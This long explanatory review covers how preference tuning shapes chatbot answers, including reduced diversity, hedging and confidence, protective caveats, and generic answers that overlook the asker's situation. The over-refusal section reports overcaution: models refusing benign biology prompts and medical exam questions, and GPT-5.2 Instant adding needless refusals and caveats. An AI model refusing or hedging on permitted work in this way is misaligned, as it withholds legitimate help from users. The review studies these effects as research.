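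DPO reduced diversity only slightly in the Think line, but SFT had left little to remove, so the small loss doesn't show that DPO is harmless. Both lines ended with about a third of their original diversity, by different routes. Nobody has yet trained the Instruct model without DPO to see whether the final stage would have reduced its diversity anyway. The two lines also used different preference data, so comparing them can't completely separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

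The last row of the table averages six models trained without SFT or DPO. It shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make answers converge, but these models were also much less capable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Reasoning before answering doesn't cause Think's lack of variety either. When the team made it answer directly, its accuracy fell, but on nearly all the tasks its answers were no more varied.

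### Losing mistakes and losing ideas

Some of the variety lost in tuning was wrong answers. Suppose a base model solves a problem correctly in 9 of 16 attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other 7. A tuned model that gets all 16 right will seem less varied even if it uses just as many correct methods.

Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects on six tasks where a program could check the answers. They calculated the average distance among all 16 answers, then among the correct ones alone. If the fall in diversity came only from removing mistakes, the correct answers should be as varied as before, so any fall among them is a real loss of diversity.

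The share of the fall in variety that remained among correct answers depended heavily on the task. It was 83% for requests with checkable constraints, such as a word limit, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% for two sets of programming problems. In programming, then, most of the lost variety was failed code. Stories and opinions cannot be split this way because they have no correct answer to check against.

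Narrowing the range of correct answers still has drawbacks. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can improve accuracy. On the grade-school problems, this voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, since Think usually gave the same answer each time. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception. When repeated answers vary less, their agreement is also a poorer guide to the model's confidence.

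Answers can vary in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. For example, two stories with no sentence in common can both describe a lonely lighthouse keeper who finds a letter. Karouzos and colleagues measured wording separately, by counting the different words and short phrases in the 16 answers and adjusting for length. On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The wording score may have risen partly because base models often get stuck repeating the same text. Someone who counted only repeated phrases would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied.

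### What happens to fiction

Li, Zhu and colleagues (*Narrative Flattening*, 2026) followed a larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through the same sequence of stages. They took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four different points, had each version of the model continue it five times, and compared the continuations with the real endings.

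One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics. Human writers tend to stay with a subject for several sentences and then jump, while an even pace gives a low score. Another was how much style varied from story to story. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| | People | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
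| Variation in style across stories (people = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The base model's style varied six times as much across stories as the human authors' did, so much of that variation was probably unwanted. SFT removed most of it, leaving the model just below the human level, and preference tuning then reduced it to about half the human level. Preference tuning had a larger effect than SFT on the variation in style among five continuations of a single opening, which fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to around 40% after DPO.

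The comparison between the base and SFT models is less controlled than the later comparisons, because the base model received only the story, while the others were also told to continue it. Li and colleagues also compared base and Instruct versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Tuning again reduced emotional intensity and made topic changes more even, but its effect on style was less consistent.

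Tuning may just make the writing more professional, since a good editor also cuts melodrama and keeps the style consistent. Li and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because they say tuning overshot and left the stories further from human levels of emotion than the base model's were. Their figures don't support that claim. Conflict appeared in about 20% of human sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's, so the final model was closer to the human rate. It was also closer on surprise and curiosity. The two models were about equally far off on neutral sentences, with the base model producing too few and the final model too many.

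Their evidence on style is more convincing. Tuning moved the continuations further from the style of the *New Yorker* authors, whose work had been professionally edited. It also nearly erased the differences in style between the three groups of stories. On a scale where zero means no difference, the largest gap between groups was 0.61 for the human endings and 0.01 for the final model's. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers what they thought of the stories, and they make no claim about which were better.

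### Different models, similar answers

Asking a second chatbot may not produce a very different answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They measured the similarity of answers by the cosine between their embeddings, with 1 indicating the same meaning. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

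Those figures overstate the convergence, because any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. The study compared them only with pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed some of the original answers, using pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported a higher figure, 61%, for all answers to the same request, so there is still real convergence.

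The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues reported that the models' metaphors for time formed two main groups, rivers and weavers. In answers from 43 of the same models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%, so one metaphor dominated and the others were rare.

It isn't clear whether people's answers would be any less formulaic, since comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that chatbots had written most of those they received.

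*Artificial Hivemind* doesn't compare base models with tuned ones, so it can't show that preference tuning is the cause. Jiang and colleagues leave the question open but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from one another's models. Olmo 3 would fit the second possibility, since its SFT examples came largely from other companies' chatbots. Such training could spread habits between models without any preference data.

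### Are the answers better for being alike?

More uniform answers may be acceptable if they are also better. When Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare stories, the finished Think and Instruct models each beat the base model more than 97% of the time, but their stories were far less varied. The models that skipped SFT and DPO kept almost all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons, which is unsurprising because nothing in their training had rewarded good stories.

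The judge was a language model and may favor the same kinds of writing as the tuned models. That bias alone is unlikely to explain a win rate as high as 97%, since base models often drift off topic or repeat themselves. The more important limitation is that the judge compared one pair of stories at a time, so it could recognize a well-told story but couldn't detect that the same model had already written 15 others much like it. Individual stories can therefore improve even as the collection becomes more repetitive. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that with larger models and more tuning, stories came closer to individual human stories but lacked the variety found across them.

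How much this matters depends on what people use the answers for. Tuning also made Olmo 3's news summaries more alike and much better, and few readers would want 16 different summaries of one article. Someone who asks for one bedtime story also loses little. The loss is greater for someone who wants twenty ideas for a novel, or for a teacher whose whole class asked a chatbot for help with the same essay.

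## Does it make answers more hedged or less?

Preference tuning can make answers more or less hedged, depending on the kind of hedging and how the training data was labelled. In question answering, the evidence suggests that it makes models less likely to express doubt. The disclaimers that users complain about probably come mainly from safety training and developers' written rules, so a chatbot can give too many of them while expressing too little doubt about its answers.

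A third kind of caution, besides epistemic hedges and protective caveats, is refusing to take a side. A chatbot asked about taking ibuprofen and paracetamol together might write only, "There are arguments for and against taking both." Refusing to take a side makes sense when people disagree about values, as they do over capital punishment, but it is unhelpful when the question has a well-established answer.

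A chatbot might write "I'm not a doctor" and then falsely state that you must wait six hours between two drugs. A user may find this answer overcautious, but a researcher counting epistemic hedges would find none, because nothing in it expresses doubt about the six-hour wait.

### Tuned models that rarely admitted doubt

The best-known evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine 2023 models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any phrase expressing certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such phrases, six of the nine models used confident ones, such as "I'm certain", significantly more often than uncertain ones, such as "I'm not sure".

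The team then compared models from different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models used more uncertain phrases than confident ones, while the RLHF model used more confident ones. Llama 2 also shifted toward confident phrases between its base and chat versions, although the smallest chat model still used more uncertain ones. The GPT-3 comparison suggests that RLHF caused the shift, because the shift appeared only after SFT. But it involves only three models, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between them.

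To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that used 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". In a separate study, they asked 25 people in the United States whether they would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Wording | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
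|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's…") | 4.03 | 86% |
| Confident ("I'm certain it's…") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Uncertain ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…") | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scored plain statements well above those that expressed confidence, but people trusted the two about equally. Training a chatbot on these scores would therefore not reward it for saying it is certain. It could score well just by leaving out expressions of uncertainty, and readers would still take its plain statements as confident.

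The reward model scores plain wording about 5.9 points higher than uncertain wording. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the plain version should therefore win about 997 of 1,000 comparisons. The preferences in the reward model's training data were far milder. Across the four datasets, uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

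As with lists and length, the reward model seems to have turned a slight preference into a strong one. The counts can't show that raters disliked the uncertain wording itself, since answers that say "I'm not sure" may also have been worse in other ways. One of the datasets was also synthetic, so some of these preferences may not have come from people.

### What readers do with a hedge

In the user study, participants saw a hard question about a capital city and the start of a reply from an imaginary AI called Marvin. They could choose to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. They never saw the answer itself, so they had to decide mostly from the reply's wording.

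Small changes in phrasing made a large difference to how often people relied on an answer. They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I think it's" 44%, "I believe it's" 64% and "It's highly likely it's" 77%. A chatbot that begins every answer with "I think" may therefore lead many people to check correct answers.

Another experiment let people learn from experience when to rely on a chatbot. Groups of 25 played 50 rounds, gaining a point for relying on a correct answer and losing one for relying on a wrong one. When the chatbot sounded confident only on correct answers and doubtful only on wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

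In a second version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable after that, but players made the right choice only 86% of the time in the later rounds. In a third version, Marvin expressed needless doubt about five correct answers, and players later recovered to 98%. This suggests misplaced confidence does more lasting damage than misplaced doubt, at least in a short trivia game. The researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably raised the scores.

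### Do newer reward models still penalise doubt?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. It tested five reward models, the one from OpenAssistant and four that were at or near the top of a current ranking.

The team took questions with known answers and wrote each reply in two ways: "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". The content was otherwise identical, which removes the worry that hedged answers are simply worse. They argued that a good reward model should rank the replies in this order:

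correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models broke the last part of this rule by scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%. In many cases, they scored a plainly stated false answer above a hedged true one.

The penalty on hedging seems to depend largely on the wording. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged replies from direct ones, and removed it. The models then tended to prefer hedged replies on questions they got wrong and direct replies on questions they got right. This means they already had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but the penalty on hedging had masked it.

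These results concern reward models, and the team didn't train a chatbot on the scores. Other training stages may also matter. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that in Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama, confident errors were 37% more common after the final RLVR stage than after DPO.

### A model that learned to hedge more

An experiment from November 2026 found the opposite effect. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that answers questions about images. GPT-4V had rated the answers in the preference data. The team counted hedges such as "appears to be" and "possibly" in the model's answers before and after training, using three sets of images and questions designed to catch invented details.

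| Test set | Hedges before | Hedges after | Answers with a hedge, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% → 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% → 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% → 55% |

Overall, hedges became 2.3 times as common. The list of hedges included "slightly" and "relatively", which usually describe degree rather than doubt, but excluding them only lowers the figure to about 2.2. The counts are not adjusted for answer length, so longer answers may explain part of the increase.

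The preference data had the same pattern. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794. Most answers in both groups had at least one hedge (60.6% of preferred and 55.5% of rejected), so the difference was mainly in the number of hedges per answer.

Liang and colleagues also relabelled answers from the same collection using a score for how well the image supported each one. With these labels, preferred and rejected answers had almost the same number of hedges, 3,032 and 2,977. This is good evidence that the preference for hedging came from the judge's ratings, not from the answers themselves.

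Newer judges showed a similar tendency. The team edited 96 answers to add hedges, an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image" and a sentence of filler. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each scored the edited answers about 8% higher on average. Because the team made all three edits together, the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to hedging.

#### Were the extra hedges warranted?

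Some of the hedging may have been justified. Before DPO, the model mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture in 35.6% of its AMBER answers and 52.7% of its Object HalBench answers. Cautious wording is reasonable for a model that makes this many mistakes. The judges may also have had good reason to prefer it, since they found invented details in more than half of the 96 original answers. It makes sense to score "there appears to be a bottle" higher than "there is a bottle" if there is no bottle. But Liang and colleagues didn't report the scores separately for true and false claims.

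After training, the share of answers with invented objects fell to 32.7% on AMBER and 43.7% on Object HalBench. Nearly every answer now contained a hedge, so seeing one gave readers very little indication of whether the answer contained a mistake. The hedges could still be useful if the model attached them to doubtful objects rather than obvious ones, but the counts don't show where it placed them.

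#### Why might the effect reverse?

One likely reason is that the labels serve different purposes. Someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania wants a name, so "I'm not sure" makes the reply less useful. But a judge checking a picture description for invented objects may think a hedge makes an error less serious.

The labels also came from different sources. GPT-4V produced the ratings for the image model, while people supplied many of the preferences that Zhou and colleagues examined. Voters on Chatbot Arena also slightly favour confident statements over answers that admit uncertainty.

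The hedges also differed in strength. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" gives readers reason not to trust the answer, while "appears to be" is hardly noticeable and can make the description sound careful. A judge could therefore reward the milder phrase and penalise the stronger one. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. To do so, researchers could ask people and LLM judges to rate the same set of answers, containing hedges of different strengths, first for usefulness and then for accuracy.

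### Where protective caveats come from

Voters on LMArena strongly dislike refusals, so training on their votes should make a chatbot more willing to help. Ordinary users' votes are therefore unlikely to be the main source of protective caveats.

Safety data, by contrast, tends to make answers more hedged. Developers train models on requests that could lead to harm, where the better response is often to decline, warn the user or offer a safer alternative. Ideally, the model would learn to do this only when the risk is real, but dangerous and harmless questions often share the same words, so it may learn to add a warning whenever someone mentions weapons, medicines or chemicals.

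Written rules can also affect the labels. In 2024, OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the company intended to give the draft to the people who create RLHF data as guidelines, and had based parts of it on documents already used for that purpose. A rater following such rules may choose an answer they wouldn't prefer as a user.

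The defaults in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* encourage more than one kind of caution. "Express uncertainty" calls for epistemic hedges, while "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" could lead a model to avoid taking sides. Another default, "Be thorough but efficient", discourages padding, so a chatbot that follows one default too strictly can break another. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

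Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants. Anthropic says the text plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. A model's stock neutral reply may therefore reflect its developer's policy as much as raters' taste.

### What over-refusal tests can show

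Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often chatbots reject harmless requests. An early one, XSTest, uses questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Current models rarely fail the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models, given 7,664 mostly harmless prompts from ten public collections, had little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal tests.

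Refusals are also common in some specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of benign biology research prompts, and the later Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA (17.4%). The three other models tested refused at most 0.4% of questions on text benchmarks such as MedQA.

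The Fable 5 result also shows why refusals and errors need separate counts. Fable 5 comes last of the four models on MedQA if refusals count as wrong answers. But it was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, while the others were right on 94.3% to 96.0% of the whole set. The refused questions may have been harder, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the low raw score clearly doesn't mean the model lacked medical knowledge.

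These figures also reflect more than preference tuning. Some developers run a separate classifier that can block a request regardless of how the chatbot would have answered. Retraining the chatbot's style wouldn't remove refusals caused by that classifier.

Over-refusal benchmarks also miss much of what annoys users. A chatbot that gives three protective caveats and then answers has not refused, so it can pass. Measuring these caveats would require counting them and checking whether each one told the user anything useful.

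### Fewer caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI announced a March update to ChatGPT's most-used model in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). The company acknowledged that the previous version could be overly cautious or preachy, and promised fewer unnecessary refusals and caveats, and less moralising before an answer.

One example was a request for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to explain the physics but refused to help anyone hit a real target at long range. It listed the kinds of help it classed as safe, gave some general formulas and asked whether the question was about a game, a story, physics or real archery.

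GPT-5.3 Instant began, "Yes — I can help with that." It asked for the arrow's weight and speed, the distance and the wind. It then worked through an example in which an arrow leaves the bow at 91 metres per second. At an angle of 45 degrees and with no air resistance, the range is the speed squared divided by the acceleration due to gravity:

91² / 9.81 ≈ 844 metres

The chatbot gave 845 metres and added that air resistance would limit a real arrow to about 200 to 350 metres. That qualification is worth keeping because without it the user might believe an impossible figure. The new answer dropped the protective caveats and kept the information about when the formula fails.

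OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. On questions about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance, the rate was 26.8% lower than for earlier models when the chatbot could search the web, and 19.7% lower when it couldn't. These reductions are relative, so for every 100 hallucinations from the earlier models, the newer one would produce about 73 with web access and 80 without. On conversations in which users had reported a factual error, the reductions were 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without.

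The release can't show whether removing caveats made the answers more accurate, because the same update also changed how the model used web results, its tone and its writing. OpenAI didn't say which changes in training produced which improvements. Better knowledge could have reduced the errors while a separate change removed the caveats. To test the connection, OpenAI would need to compare two versions of the model that differed only in their training on caveats.

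The accuracy tests were also OpenAI's own, and the announcement gives no underlying error rates. The conversations with reported errors were chosen for mistakes that ChatGPT had already made, so a different model might do better on them partly by making different mistakes. Still, the figures are some evidence that a developer can cut caveats without making a chatbot less accurate overall.

### Reflexive qualification

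Removing disclaimers doesn't necessarily stop a chatbot from qualifying everything it says. In a November post on the forum LessWrong, *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) says models from OpenAI and Anthropic habitually add small objections. Horn gives an example from Claude Opus 5.5, "the literal claim is wrong, but a weaker version of it is plausible", and says such language appears constantly, even when the right answer is a simple yes or no.

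This is one person's impression, and the post gives no counts to support it. Horn suggests several possible causes, including efforts to avoid sycophancy and rewards for sounding nuanced. Both are plausible. A model trained not to agree too readily might learn to include a small disagreement in every reply.

The closest measurement comes from *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026), which compared 75 essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 with 150 by people, half of them experts. The study distinguished hedges that limit a claim or point to evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but does neither.

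The chatbots' essays contained performed hesitancy about once every nine sentences, compared with once every 17 or 18 in the human essays. Their rate of useful hedges was between those of the experts and the other writers. Despite instructions to take a clear position, the chatbots left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for experts and 8% for the other writers.

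Those instructions also told them to discuss a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have encouraged some of the hesitation. Bakhshi thinks the instructions reduced it, but there was no version without them for comparison. A language model did the marking, and no one systematically checked its decisions against human judgements.

The essays therefore support part of Horn's complaint, but they don't show that preference tuning is responsible, because the study included no base models or earlier training stages. They also can't show whether the hesitation matched real doubt. There is some reason to think it often doesn't. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* and found that the same hedge could go with different levels of internal confidence from one task to another. A more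 direct test of Horn's complaint would be to give chatbots claims known to be true and count how often the chatbots weakened them.

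## Does it make answers ignore the asker's situation?

Small experiments have shown that preference tuning can teach a chatbot to give everyone the answer that most raters liked. It may also discourage chatbots from asking about the user's situation, although they ask few questions even before preference tuning. There is only indirect evidence that it makes them drop the qualifications that limit a claim.

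### One score for people who want different things

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brief answer to some question nine times in ten, and the other 40% prefer a detailed one nine times in ten. If a developer pools their votes, the share of comparisons that the brief answer wins is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 58% win rate for the brief answer means a reward gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. With β at 0.1, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the brief answer by exp(gap/β), or about 25. A model that started out giving each answer half the time would end up giving the brief one about 96% of the time, even to askers who want detail. The reward model predicts the pooled votes perfectly, but the 58% comes from combining raters with different preferences, and no individual rater prefers brevity at that rate.

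The result changes if the prompt reveals which type of person is asking, for example by ending with "in one sentence, please". The reward model can then learn a separate gap for each type. Both gaps are ln 9, or about 2.2, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by more than three billion, so practically everyone gets the kind of answer they usually prefer.

The chatbot could also ask how long an answer the user wants. The wrong kind of answer lowers an asker's reward by 2.2 points, so giving everyone the brief answer lowers the average reward by 0.4 × 2.2, or about 0.9 points. If a point is worth the same to both groups, asking is worthwhile whenever the extra turn reduces the average user's reward by less than that.

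Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what they need the answer for and which instructions they were following. They prove that when hidden context affects raters' choices, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives, if raters compare every pair equally often.

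Borda count can favour a generic answer that few people like best. Suppose a chatbot could answer "How do antibiotics work?" with a simple explanation, a technical one or a general overview. Schoolchildren, who make up 40% of raters, rank the simple answer first, the overview second and the technical answer last. Biology students, another 40%, have the reverse ranking. The remaining 20% like the overview best and have no preference between the other two. The overview then beats each alternative in 60% of comparisons. If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to give each answer before fine-tuning, about 97% of askers get the overview.

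That may be a sensible compromise when the model can't get information about the asker. Pooling does more harm when an answer matters a great deal to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and takes 1 point from each of the others, including it gains 1.2 points per student on average, but 80% of students would still prefer an answer without it.

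The votes record which answer each student preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always tell which answer has the higher average value, even with unlimited data. The ranking from votes does match the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, since it would favour whoever has the most extreme views.

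Real preference data also contains hidden context. In HH-RLHF, half of the comparisons come from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness, but the reward model isn't given that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels. Training on both gave 25.1%, a compromise neither group of raters was asked to make.

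### What happens to a minority

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward must serve a group worse the smaller its share of the raters and the more distinctive its preferences. The first test used GPT-2, a small early language model, on film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. RLHF made the reviews very positive but left them longer than the minority wanted, even though a review can be both positive and short.

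They then used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes and varied the size of each group. The table shows how often a single reward model picked the answer each group preferred.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 : 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 : 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 : 1 | 72% | 42% |

When the groups were equal in size, the reward model did fairly well for both, which suggests their tastes overlapped. When one group was twice as large as the other, the model did no better than chance for the smaller group.

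The chatbots trained on these rewards showed the same pattern. With equal groups, GPT-4 preferred the tuned chatbot to the original 56% of the time when judging for the first group and 52% when judging for the second. When the second group was the minority, its figure fell to between 44% and 48%, so by this measure those users would have been better off with the original model. The test used only 50 prompts, and the differences among the three unequal group ratios look like noise.

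This is direct evidence that preference tuning can cause the first form of context-flattening. But the researchers built the disagreement into the data, so the experiment can't show how much flattening occurs in a commercial chatbot. Real users also reveal information about themselves in their prompts that a reward model can use.

### How much do questions leave out?

Many questions reveal little about the person asking. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,580 questions from five datasets used to test chatbots, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Three language models all labelled 1,881 of these, just over half, as needing more context. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on whether the asker has high blood pressure.

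The team had language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each of the 1,881 queries, with a set of possible replies to each question. They kept only the follow-ups that all three models considered important, then picked one reply to each so that the replies described a consistent imaginary asker. People who checked a sample rated about 76% of the follow-up questions as important and about 90% of the sets of replies as realistic.

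People and LLM judges then compared answers from pairs of chatbots in three conditions. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the judges saw the added context. In the second, only the judges saw it, and in the third, both did. These are the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, leaving out ties:

| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o / Gemini | LLM judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
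| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Chatbots and judges | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

The winner changed when both the chatbots and the judges saw the context. Human judges picked a different winner only when the chatbots had also seen it, probably more because GPT-4o used the information better than because people judged differently. LLM judges picked a different winner even for the original answers, which were written without it. Agreement among LLM judges rose by 3 to 11 points across the three pairs of chatbots. Agreement among human judges rose by 3 to 9 points, but the increase was statistically significant for only one pair. Judges with context also gave style, tone or length as their reason less often, by 5 to 7 points.

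This matters for preference tuning because an LLM judge that sees only the question has to guess who asked it.

#### Whom does the default answer suit?

Malaviya and colleagues also looked at which users GPT-4o was in effect writing for when it got no context. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer's relevance to different kinds of people. It rated the answers as more relevant to people with a basic understanding of the subject than to experts, and more relevant to Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults than to other groups.

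The team checked some of these ratings against human ratings, using 25 questions each for age, culture and income. The correlation was 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the income result is weak. The study also tested a finished product, so a tilt towards Western readers could have come from the base model's training text rather than from raters' preferences.

Telling the model about the asker helps, but GPT-4o's answers still suited some users better than others when it had their details. The gaps were largest for preferred length, level of detail, gender and age.

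### Answering instead of asking

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) argues that ordinary preference labels may train a chatbot not to ask for important details missing from a user's question, because a rater who compares two replies sees a clarifying question but not the better answer it would lead to. It adds that raters may find even a wrong or long-winded attempt more helpful than a clarifying question.

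An experiment by Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, supports this. They used short factual questions that people had interpreted in different ways, and simulated a user for each interpretation. For one set of labels, the simulated users replied to the model's clarifying question and then judged its final answer. If asking a clarifying question did no better than answering directly, the label favored the direct answer, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needlessly.

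The team compared this with ordinary labels, which consider only the first reply. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the new labels improved F1 by 4 to 5 points. F1 combines the share of expected answers a model gives with the share of its answers that are right. Labels based on the next turn also made models about 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask. Preference tuning can therefore encourage good questions if the labels reflect what the questions achieve.

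#### Did tuning reduce the number of questions?

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study of the training stages. The researchers gave models the start of emotional-support conversations, which online crowd workers had held for a research dataset, and had the models write the supporter's next message. They counted three ways of building a shared understanding: follow-up questions, clarifying questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". To separate the effects of training, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SFT and then DPO.

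| Share of messages | People | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |

DPO seems to have reduced follow-up questions, although the margins of error overlap. Clarifying questions were already rare after SFT, and DPO didn't make them rarer, so preference tuning doesn't explain why they are rare in this model.

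Shaikh and colleagues put more weight on timing, which they measured by how often the model and the human supporter did the same thing at the same point, adjusted for chance. This agreement showed no trend during SFT but fell steadily during DPO for all three behaviours. It also fell by about 40% on average in a group of Llama models tuned on human preferences with DPO or PPO.

The preference data gives a likely reason. In UltraFeedback, the AI-labelled dataset used for DPO, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures count any answer with a question mark, including those that only ask rhetorical questions or close with an offer of more help.

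Telling a model to ask more follow-up questions didn't solve the problem. With such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked them in 42% of its messages, well above the human rate, but still often at the wrong moments.

### How well do current models ask?

These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024. Developers now test for this skill directly. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for marking the replies, according to *Medmarks* (2026). One of HealthBench's seven themes is context-seeking, which means noticing that an important fact is missing and asking for it.

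HealthBench also marks models down for asking questions at the wrong time. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a message about a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen level is dropping. One criterion gives five points for *not* seeking unnecessary context, since the sender needs emergency help.

DR. INFO, a medical assistant from the researchers' own company, scored 0.62 for context and 0.68 overall on the benchmark's hardest 1,000 conversations. GPT-5 scored 0.46 overall on the same conversations. The context score covers both asking for missing facts and using those already given, so a model could score well without asking much.

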